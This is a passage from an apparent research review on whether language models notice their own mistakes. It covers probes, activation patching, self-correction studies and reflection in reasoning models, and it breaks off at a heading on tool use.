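When Gemma flagged an error, it gave a different answer the second time in 97 per cent of cases. It also changed 27 per cent of the wrong answers it had just endorsed. Of the 856 wrong answers it replaced, it had flagged 528 and endorsed 328, so it often revised an answer without reporting an error, as people sometimes do. Only about a third of the replacements were right, whether or not Gemma had flagged the original. Accuracy rose to 79.2 per cent, a net gain of roughly 270 correct answers.

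That gain is harder to interpret than the verdicts. The prompt for the second answer set no length limit, and the replies often contained reasoning or hedging, so some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, and its grades agreed with simple string matching for 93.2 per cent of the first answers but only 83.8 per cent of the second. String matching is unreliable for long replies, so the disagreement doesn't show that GPT-4o graded them wrongly, but the gain of 3.7 points is small compared with that disagreement.

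### Stated confidence against log-probability

Gemma always wrote the most probable token, but a purely first-order judge could still reject the answers with the smallest lead in probability over the alternatives. In that case, an answer's log-probability should predict whether the judge accepts it.

Over all the answers it did so modestly, with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding Gemma's stated confidence raised this to 0.832. The comparison is more informative for wrong answers alone, since there a signal can't predict the verdict just by tracking which answers are right. On those, log-probability scored 0.481, which is no better than guessing, while stated confidence scored 0.737. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 0.530 and 0.703 for the same comparison. The difference is unexplained, but the gap is in the same direction.)

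If Gemma gives two wrong answers with the same log-probability but says it is almost certain of one and doubtful of the other, it tends to reject the doubtful one when asked to judge them. The stated confidence and the judgment must therefore share some information that log-probability lacks, as they would if both drew on a second-order signal. Kumaran and colleagues compare this signal to recognition in human memory, where someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that the one that came to mind is wrong.

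The extra information may still be inaccurate. Stated confidence was slightly worse than log-probability at predicting whether Gemma's answers were right (AUROC 0.74 against 0.76). The confidence and verdict questions are also nearly the same, so a shared habit, such as trusting any answer on a familiar topic, could make the replies agree. The verdicts are better evidence that the extra information is accurate. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, log-probability's AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a d' of about 1.0, well below the verdicts' 1.67. The comparison is rough because the 1.67 comes from a single, very lax cut-off.

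The log-probability in these tests was also an average over the answer's tokens, which leaves out how probable the rival answers were. A first-order account that included the rivals' probabilities might do better. The results rule out the simplest version, in which the model judges its answer only by how probable its own words were.

### The line break after the answer

In the verification prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request to check it, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request, which comes later. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on these activations to predict whether Gemma would go on to output Y or N. This probe was a weighted sum of the activations, with the weights set to predict the output as well as possible.

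At layer 30 of 62, the probe predicted the coming verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of log-probability, stated confidence and the answer's correctness scored 0.908. On wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958, compared with 0.715 for log-probability and stated confidence together. A classifier given only the lengths and common words of the question and answer scored 0.564.

The figures of 0.986 and 0.958 measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdicts on its own answers. Gemma judges most of its wrong answers to be right, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would make the same mistakes. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The probe does show that most of the information that decides the verdict is present before the model reaches the request for one.

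These activations come from Gemma reading its answer in a new prompt, so they are not a memory of having written it. In an earlier paper, Kumaran and other colleagues found a similar signal for stated confidence at the token just after the answer.

The signal also seems to reflect more than how hard the question is. The researchers had Gemma answer each question 20 times with some randomness and counted the correct answers to estimate how reliably it recalls the fact. A probe for that number used a direction in the activations almost completely unrelated to the one that predicted the verdict.

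Kumaran and colleagues also used a probe to predict which revisions would succeed. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma replaced, the probe scored 0.614, while the model's stated confidence, log-probability and strength of verdict together scored 0.475. They conclude that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. If so, the signal is weak, since the probe would rank an unsuccessful revision above a successful one almost 39% of the time.

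### Does the verdict depend on that signal?

Probes can find information that a model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's verdicts depend on the line break. They altered the model's activations on 1,000 questions, a technique called activation patching.

They first hid the answer from the model by replacing the activations at its tokens with averages from other questions, which cut d' from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15, or the last token of the prompt at layer 35, recovered all of it. Restoring the token just after the line break had no effect, although a probe could also predict the verdict from that token.

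In the opposite test, they left the answer intact and replaced the activations at a single token with an average. Replacing the activations at the line break made almost no difference at any layer. Replacing those at the last token of the answer lowered d' to −0.21 at layer 22 but had no effect by layer 30. Replacing both at layer 27 gave a d' of 0.31, compared with 0.82 when they replaced only the answer token. So the line break holds enough information to support a verdict, but Gemma can do without it, apparently because the end of the answer carries much the same information.

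Neither test fully isolates an evaluation of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the answer's last token holds both the answer and any judgment of it, and they treat the line break as a better place to look for the judgment. But the line break can also draw on the answer. Restoring the line break may only give later layers the answer, which they then evaluate.

### Answers that Gemma did not write

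If the signal evaluates whatever text the model has read, it should also work on wrong answers the model didn't write. For 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers (foils). One was plausible, one was on topic but clearly wrong, and one came from a different subject. The prompt labeled each foil "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer".

| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share endorsed | d' | c |
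| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Clearly wrong foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

Gemma rejected the foils far more readily than its own mistakes, and the more absurd the foil, the more readily Gemma rejected it. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the change in bias in two ways. In one place they say the bias towards "correct" is specific to answers the model generated itself, and in another they attribute it to how hard the answer is to evaluate.

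The experiment can't distinguish between these, because the author of the answer, the label in the prompt and what the model knew all changed together. Gemma's own wrong answers were all on questions it had failed, but it had answered most of the foil questions correctly, so it could compare the foil with an answer it knew. Its revisions fit this explanation. When Gemma replaced a foil, the new answer was right 83 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with about a third when it replaced its own mistake.

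### A smaller model and a second task

Qwen 2.5 7B, an older and smaller open model, showed the same pattern on 3,500 of the trivia questions. It got 58.5 per cent right at first and 63.2 per cent on the second attempt. It endorsed 95 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a d' of 1.63, about the same as Gemma's, and a bias of −0.83, smaller than Gemma's. On wrong answers, stated confidence again predicted the verdict better than log-probability did (0.655 against 0.534). Over all answers, though, log-probability predicted it better (0.750 against 0.703), so the advantage of stated confidence is less general than Gemma's results suggest.

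A probe at Qwen's line break predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.961, and 0.917 on wrong answers. It predicted whether revisions would succeed with an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.575 for the model's other signals. The patching results were also similar, except that hiding the answer only lowered d' from 1.44 to 0.83. The model probably gets some information from the question alone about whether its answer is likely to be wrong.

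The second task was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma endorsed almost all its answers on two of these three kinds of item, so Kumaran and colleagues analysed only the 3,395 neutral ones, where the verdicts varied. Even there, its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with a d' of 0.53. Among the answers it endorsed, it was more confident in the wrong ones than in the right ones. The probe still predicted the verdict at 0.868. It predicted successful revisions at 0.862, much better than on trivia, though a task with three possible answers leaves only two to choose from after a mistake.

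If Gemma had a single internal error signal, a probe trained on one task should work on the other. The verdict probe trained on MNLI did well on trivia (0.934), but the trivia probe did poorly on MNLI (0.587). The probes for successful revisions did not transfer in either direction. The tasks may share part of a signal for the verdict, but there is no evidence that they share a signal for whether a mistake can be fixed.

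### Wrong sums

Arithmetic makes it easier to see how a model checks an answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They recorded its activations at the equals sign, before it wrote any of the answer, and focused on the answer's first digit, where it made most of its mistakes.

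One set of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct digit. Both exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, even though the model got half the sums in the test wrong. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the deeper layers hold partial, noisy information about the right result than that the probes learned to add, because other probes could already read the two numbers almost perfectly at layer 5, where none could yet find the sum. Probes that predicted whether the model's digit would be right were over 90 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

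The researchers then used such a probe to help the model correct itself. They ran it on 685 single steps from addition word problems, and it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they inserted a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. The best wordings fixed 21 of the 178 errors (11.8 per cent) and kept all 22 correct steps correct. A message saying that the step was definitely wrong fixed only 16 errors and made one correct step wrong.

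Even when an outside detector found the error and the prompt pointed it out, the model mostly failed to fix it. The probes also don't show that the model notices its errors. The researchers trained them on the correct answers, and a classifier may extract an error signal from the activations that the model doesn't act on.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examines how small models check a sum. The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights on texts with planted errors. A typical text contains the equation 5 + 8 = 16 and the conclusion that Jane has 13 apples, and the model has to continue it with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers traced which connections inside the model affected that word, and found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the model's connections were enough to reproduce the behaviour.

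Many of these connections ran through certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that control which earlier tokens influence the current one. These heads, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, responded strongly when the digits of the sum matched the digits of the final answer. A model that relies on them should miss an error that appears in both places. When the text said that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore had 16 apples, Qwen 2.5 1.5B judged only about 12 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 60 per cent when the two numbers differed. Replacing the activations of six of these heads with those from a text with mismatched numbers greatly improved the model's detection of the repeated error.

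All four models could work out 5 + 8 correctly. But they compared digits in their lower and middle layers, and the correct sum became readable only in higher layers, too late for the comparison to use it. When the researchers copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen back into layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 per cent.

In Fleming and Daw's terms, the rater here is independent of the actor but has poor information about the problem. It checks only whether two numbers match, which doesn't show whether they are right. This may be true only of small models adding single digits. The experimenters also planted every error, so the study doesn't show how the models would judge their own sums.

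### Does a model know more about its errors than another model could?

Kumaran and colleagues did not have a second model judge Gemma's answers, so their results don't show whether Gemma has any special access to its own mistakes. Researchers have argued for several years over whether models have such access. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models could estimate quite accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues found that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer is true, mostly at the tokens that state the answer. They also found that a model can encode the right answer internally while consistently writing a wrong one.

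In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) review the doubts that followed. Seo and colleagues attributed much of the probes' success to superficial patterns in the questions. Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as one built for a single model. According to Chi and colleagues, a model is in the same internal state whether it retrieves a false fact or a true one.

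Ashuach and colleagues then tested this directly with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it read the question or another model's. On the full sets of questions, the model's own activations gave no clear advantage. However, the models tended to fail on the same questions, agreeing in about 80 per cent of the factual cases and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. Signs of failure in one model's activations are therefore a good clue that another model will fail too, which could hide any private knowledge the second model has.

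To remove the clue, the researchers scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent in every combination of model and dataset. In mathematics they still had none. This suggests that a model's activations carry a little extra information about which facts that model can retrieve. But the probes used only the question, so they predicted errors in advance and did not test whether a model notices an error after making it.

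Other researchers have compared a model's own uncertainty with the reaction of a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first one's answer and measure how surprising it finds the words:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(t)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p(t) is the probability that the second model gave to each one. If it gave every token a probability of one half, the surprise is 2, and if it gave every token one in a hundred, the surprise is 100. In their example, Llama 3 8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen 2.5 7B gives that year a low probability.

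On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not need to be stronger than the first. Results on TriviaQA were mixed. When Qwen 2.5 7B checked Llama 3 8B, Qwen's surprise scored 0.772, while Llama's own surprise scored 0.885.

Gorbett and Jana argue that no model can detect its own confident errors by introspection, because it has already committed to the answer. The argument holds for first-order signals, which include all the uncertainty measures in their main comparison. But Gemma's judgments of its own trivia answers suggest that it doesn't hold for everything a model computes about a finished answer.

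A second judge is most useful when a model repeats the same mistake consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement* (2026) found that even when a model's repeated answers agreed with each other, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested a judge with very little independence, a copy of the same small model with its weights rounded more coarsely. Adding the copy's disagreement improved error detection only slightly, as one would expect if the model and its copy share most of their mistakes.

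The best results from using a model's own internals to predict whether its answer is right are in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025). Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a small network, Gnosis, to make this prediction from the model's activations and attention patterns over the whole answer. On TriviaQA, Gnosis judged the answers of three of the four models tested better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, did. It scored 0.86 to Gemini's 0.75 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B, but 0.87 to Gemini's 0.90 for Qwen3 1.7B.

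The comparison favours Gnosis, which was trained on answers already marked right or wrong. A more even test used a version of Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge the answers of larger models in the same family. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.86 on the 4B reasoning model's answers, compared with 0.89 for the version trained on the 4B model itself. For the 8B model, the scores were 0.84 and 0.86. Most of what Gnosis detects is therefore available to a related model that reads the same text. The version trained on the model itself has an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.03, about as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions.

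### Newer and larger models

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models had to produce each fact in one query, accept the correct value in another, and reject an altered value in a third. For facts with moderate coverage in public sources, the models could often tell the right value from the wrong one when they couldn't produce it. They could do both for facts with good coverage and neither for facts with very little.

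Davidson and colleagues saw the same order when they trained eight open models on invented facts: each model learned to verify a fact before it could state it. This could be one origin of a second-order signal, because knowledge too weak to produce the right answer might be enough to reject a wrong one. However, when the researchers retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one when verifying.

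The experimenters supplied all the values to be checked, so these results don't measure how often GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would catch its own mistakes.

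## Does a model notice its mistakes in the middle of a longer task?

A model writing a ten-step solution is usually not asked to check its work halfway. If it makes a mistake at step four and doesn't notice while writing step five, the later steps may build on the mistake. Researchers first studied this as self-correction, which covers both noticing an error and repairing it, so the early results are hard to interpret.

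### Asking a model to review its reasoning

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the popular claim that a model can improve its reasoning by criticising its own work. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then answered again using that feedback. Huang and colleagues reproduced the large gains that earlier studies had reported from this procedure. GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

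But in this version the software checked each answer against the answer key and ended the review as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, it could have raised its score just by switching to another option each time.

Without the answer key, the gains disappeared. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5 fell slightly in maths, to 74.7 per cent, and sharply on common sense, to 41.8 per cent. In maths, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent and Llama 2 70B from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo lost only a point or two, which could be chance in a sample of 200 questions. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy.

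GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than fixed a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. They may be right, but accuracy after revision can't establish this, because a model could notice an error and then fail to fix it.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the five kinds, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped a word from its list at the fourth step but wrote the complete list in the right order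 at the fifth, so checking only the final answer would have missed the error.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.9 per cent. PaLM 2, judging solutions it had written, reached about 25 per cent at most. When asked about each step separately, the models flagged more of the error-free solutions, perhaps because each extra question was another chance for a false alarm.

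To test repair, Tyen and colleagues cut each flawed solution off just before the marked step. PaLM 2 rewrote that step, with some randomness, until the new version differed from the original or eight tries had failed, and then finished the solution. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18 to 44 per cent of the wrong answers. Some solutions with right answers also contained a faulty step, and rewriting it made up to 11 per cent of the originally right answers wrong. Cutting at a random step also corrected 5 to 22 per cent of the wrong answers, so part of the gain came from trying again.

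PaLM 2 received the correct beginning of a solution and wrote a new continuation. It was not told about the error and did not have to work out what had gone wrong in the old continuation. The usual summary of this result, that models can repair their errors once someone tells them where they are, therefore slightly overstates it.

Whether such a repair helps also depends on how often the model was already right. On the puzzle with the largest gain, Tyen and colleagues calculate that accuracy would rise from 50 to 68.6 per cent for one model but fall from 99 to 92.8 per cent for another, because the second has many more right answers to lose. They also simulated error-finders of varying quality and found that, on most of the puzzles, the finder had to be right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time before the gains outweighed the losses. No model they tested reached that level overall.

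Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed this research up to May 2024. They similarly concluded that models can generally improve an answer if they get reliable feedback on it, but struggle to produce such feedback on their own answers. They call "feedback generation" the bottleneck. It involves more than noticing a mistake, since good feedback also includes where the mistake is and what is wrong with it.

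They found no major study in which a model, tested under fair conditions on a general task, improved its answers using only feedback it was prompted to write. Some of the successful studies had used the answer key. Others had started with a weak prompt and given the model necessary instructions only when asking it to review its answer. Huang and colleagues tested a task that requires writing text with certain given words. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent, and a round of self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

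Kamoi and colleagues allow exceptions. A model can check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time, which is easier than thinking of them all. Models also correct themselves well when they can run their code and see whether it works, or after training on many examples of feedback. But the survey rejects the general assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Later work has not obviously overturned this conclusion for written solutions. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) cites research in which even leading models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's answer.

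### Detection without repair, and repair without detection

Kamoi and colleagues recommended measuring the quality of a model's feedback directly, as well as the accuracy of its revised answers. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, takes a similar approach, dividing self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. The study dates from January 2026 but used models that were already old (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat). Each model attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li tested it only on the solutions it had got wrong.

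| Model | Wrong solutions | Called incorrect when asked | Corrected on request | Corrected with its own guess at the location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 errors when asked whether the solution was correct, but corrected 43 when asked to check and fix its work. It therefore corrected at least 28 errors that it had not recognised under the other prompt. Gemma also corrected some wrong trivia answers that it had not reported as wrong, and in laboratory experiments people correct errors they don't report.

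Li never asked the models about their correct solutions, so there is no false-alarm rate and no way to compute d'. GPT-3.5's 82 per cent may therefore not reflect better monitoring than Claude's 10 per cent.

Li draws two further conclusions that the data support less well. One is that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because the errors are "deeper". DeepSeek, the strongest model, had the lowest correction rate, but that rate is 5 out of 30, and its confidence interval (6 to 35 per cent) includes the other two models' results. The models also classified their own errors as shallow or deep, which assumes they have some of the insight being tested.

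Hints about the location of the error hurt two of the three models, but DeepSeek went from 5 corrections to 8 with them. This contradicts the other conclusion, that the hints hurt all three. The hints were also the models' own guesses, so they may often have pointed to the wrong step.

### Confidence at the first wrong step

All of these studies asked the model to look back at a finished solution. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether models register a mistake as they make it. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4) solved maths problems step by step. After every step, they had to state, as percentages, their confidence in that step alone and their confidence that everything so far was correct (the "on-track" rating).

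Each model made eight attempts at each of 400 or 550 problems, 15,200 attempts in all. Theron kept the problems that a model got right between 15 and 85 per cent of the time, so that its failures were on problems it could solve. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then marked the first wrong step in each solution, with access to the correct solution but not the confidence ratings. On 100 flawed solutions from an existing benchmark, it picked exactly the right step 85 times, and it agreed with Theron's blind marking on 28 of 30 solutions from the experiment. This left 2,017 solutions with a marked error.

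| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions with a marked error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Mean on-track rating at the first wrong step | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Rating fell by 10 points or more at a wrong step | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| The same at a comparable right step | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC of the on-track rating, within position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

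The ratings hardly moved when the models went wrong. Most models' confidence dropped noticeably only now and then. Llama's did so more often, and about twice as often at wrong steps as at right ones. If a ten-point drop counts as reporting an error, Llama's d' is about 0.4, which is better than chance, but more than nine in ten of its errors came without such a drop.

"Within position" in the last row means that Theron compared steps only with others at the same position, such as third steps with third steps. This correction is needed because a solution stays off track after its first error. Late steps are therefore off track more often than early ones, and step number alone could give an AUROC of about 0.7. With the correction, the ratings were close to chance.

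The models also failed to combine their uncertainty across steps. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. The on-track rating should therefore have fallen as a solution grew longer. Instead, it stayed close to the rating for the latest step, and at the first error Qwen's on-track rating was on average 9 points higher than its step ratings implied.

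### Inserting doubt

In the second half of his experiment, Theron tested how doubt supplied by someone else affects a model. He cut the solutions off right after the first wrong step, wrote new confidence ratings into the model's turn, and let the model continue. Both ratings were 95 per cent in one condition and 10 per cent in another, and the two conditions were otherwise identical.

| Problems solved in the end | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
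| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a wrong step, rating set to 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| After a wrong step, rating set to 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| After a right step, rating set to 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| After a right step, rating set to 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

A low on-track rating raised the models' error recovery rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The gain was larger in three of the models when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the rating was below 50 per cent. With that instruction, Qwen and Phi-4 recovered from about 38 per cent of their errors and Llama from about 33 per cent.

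The same doubt lowered the share of problems solved when it came after correct steps. The drop was largest for Llama with the instruction to re-examine, from 76.2 to 53.4 per cent.

Theron also searched the continuations for words such as "wait" and "recalculate". With a low rating and the instruction, Llama reconsidered after 92.3 per cent of wrong steps and 91.7 per cent of right ones. Phi-4 did so after 83.5 per cent of both, and the other two models showed only small differences. In signal-detection terms, the low rating greatly shifted the models' cut-off for reconsidering but gave them almost no sensitivity to whether a step was wrong.

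Anyone who wants to use this in practice needs a separate error-finder that is right often enough. If a share p of its alarms are at real errors, the expected change in accuracy per alarm is

p × (gain after wrong steps) − (1 − p) × (loss after right steps),

which is above zero only if

p > loss / (gain + loss).

Without the extra instruction, Llama's score rises 10.2 points when an alarm is genuine and falls 13.0 when it is false, so at least 56 per cent of alarms must be genuine for interrupting to help overall. With the instruction, this threshold ranges from about 21 per cent for Phi-4 to 81 per cent for Mistral, though Phi-4's figure is uncertain because it comes from few problems. False alarms are more likely in longer solutions. An error-finder with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step has only a 77 per cent chance of getting through five correct steps without interrupting.

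The experiment separates monitoring from control, as Nelson and Narens did for human memory. The models' ratings carried almost no information about their errors, yet the ratings influenced what the models did next. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is noticing rather than repair. Noticing does seem to be a bottleneck for these models in this format, but repair was poor too. When he inserted a sentence identifying the step that contained an error, without the extra instruction, the models recovered in only 13 to 43 per cent of cases, although they could solve the same problems from scratch at least some of the time.

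### Why the ratings may understate what the models register

Theron considers three explanations for the flat confidence ratings. The model may tend to continue as if a step were true because it has just written it. It may be unable to check a step of this difficulty. Or it may have some internal sign of the error that its rating doesn't reflect.

Phi-4 was better at maths than the other three models and no better at monitoring, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But Phi-4 gave a rating close to 100 nearly every time, and when almost all the ratings are tied, the AUROC has to be near 0.5, whether or not the model has registered its mistakes. Phi-4 may also interpret the scale differently. Replacing its own ratings with 95 per cent raised the share of continuations containing words of reconsideration from 0.5 to 20.5 per cent, perhaps because 95 is a low rating for Phi-4,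 although it solved no more problems.

Theron did not compare the ratings with the log-probabilities of the steps or show the models their own unfinished solutions in a new prompt, though either comparison would help. Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers came from a separate prompt and had a d' of 1.67, much better than any result here, but the model, the task and the form of the question were all different.

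Theron tested no reasoning models and says the findings may not extend to them. One reason they may not is that developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct final answers. A model that stops after a bad step and tries something else will earn more rewards than one that carries on, so the training could produce a kind of monitoring that ordinary chat models lack. This monitoring would affect what the model does, but perhaps not a percentage it has to write.

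### What comes before "wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" in the middle of a solution and then check a step, start again or try another method. This behavior, called backtracking, looks like a person noticing a mistake. Two studies from 2025 looked inside one small reasoning model to find what triggers backtracking. DeepSeek made the model by training Llama 3.1 8B on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1.

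Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, averaged a model's activations at points shortly before it backtracked and subtracted its overall average. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model was writing made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction worked best when it came from tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, so the model starts to change course before it writes a word like "wait".

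More surprisingly, a direction taken from the original Llama, which had never had the reasoning training, worked about as well in the reasoning-trained model, though it caused no backtracking in the original Llama itself. Ward and colleagues infer that the training taught the model to act on something it already represented. This is compatible with a signal that was present but unused, but they did not establish what the direction represents. It was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and sometimes inactive where backtracking did. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often.

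Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, broke the same model's activations down into 32,768 features and picked out the 50 that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. They then strengthened individual features while the model worked on one example problem. Some made it return to its first approach, others made it express uncertainty or wrap up its answer, and many of the promoting features just made it repeat "wait" over and over.

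They then strengthened four of the features, one at a time, and tested the model on 100 maths problems, 81 of which it had originally solved. Each change made the solutions longer, by 21 to 45 per cent, but none improved accuracy much. The model solved 79 to 84 problems with three of the features and only 61 with the fourth.

Neither study checked whether the step before a "wait" was wrong, so they explain how the model comes to backtrack but don't show that it does so in response to mistakes. Troitskii and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who trained probes that predicted with high accuracy whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were right. As with the probes for sums, though, the model may not use the information that the probes detect.

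### How often reflection changes a wrong answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues measured what this reflection achieves in *First Try Matters* (2025). They collected 3,427 solutions to problems from five maths sets from each of eight reasoning models released in 2025, ranging from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion for DeepSeek's full R1. Another model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. People checked a sample of these marks and judged about 94 per cent of them correct. The text between one such answer and the next counted as a reflection.

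Over 90 per cent of the reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Most of the first answers were right, and a good monitor should confirm right answers, so these figures don't show that the models fail to notice their errors. A solution can also contain several reflections on the same answer, which lowers the percentage further. What happened to the wrong first answers is a fairer test.

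| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net gain as a share of wrong first answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

The last column divides the rise in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. The result is between 7 and 19 per cent for all eight models. This is a net figure, so the models corrected somewhat more errors than this and also changed some right answers to wrong ones. Reflection helps, unlike the reviews that Huang and colleagues requested from older models, but it leaves most wrong first answers uncorrected.

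The amount of reflection also didn't match the need for it. Most of the models produced more candidate answers on the easiest set of problems than on the two hardest. Magistral Small, for example, averaged 9.3 per solution on the easy problems and about 4 on the hard ones.

Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on example solutions that stopped after one to six candidate answers. The models trained on the most reflection were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers, while better use of reflection added only 0.3. The examples with more reflection apparently taught the models to solve problems but did very little to help them correct wrong answers.

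This evidence has a large gap because the method starts counting only when the model reaches its first candidate answer. If a model makes a slip at step four, then writes "Wait" and fixes it at step five, that correction counts toward the accuracy of the first answer. The study therefore shows that reasoning models rarely overturn a complete answer, but it provides little evidence of how well they catch mistakes before reaching one.

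Some experimental models reason without writing anything, by passing their activations through repeated steps of computation before they answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which option such a model favoured at each step of a multiple-choice question. In 32 per cent of cases, the model favoured one option for at least three steps, then switched to another and gave that as its answer. The abandoned option was the wrong one most similar in meaning to the question in 72 per cent of these cases, and the final answer was right in 52 per cent.

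The paper describes this as directed error correction. It resembles the way people swerved towards the other target in the dot experiment. Such revisions can improve accuracy without any separate judgment that a mistake has occurred.

### Failed steps in work with tools

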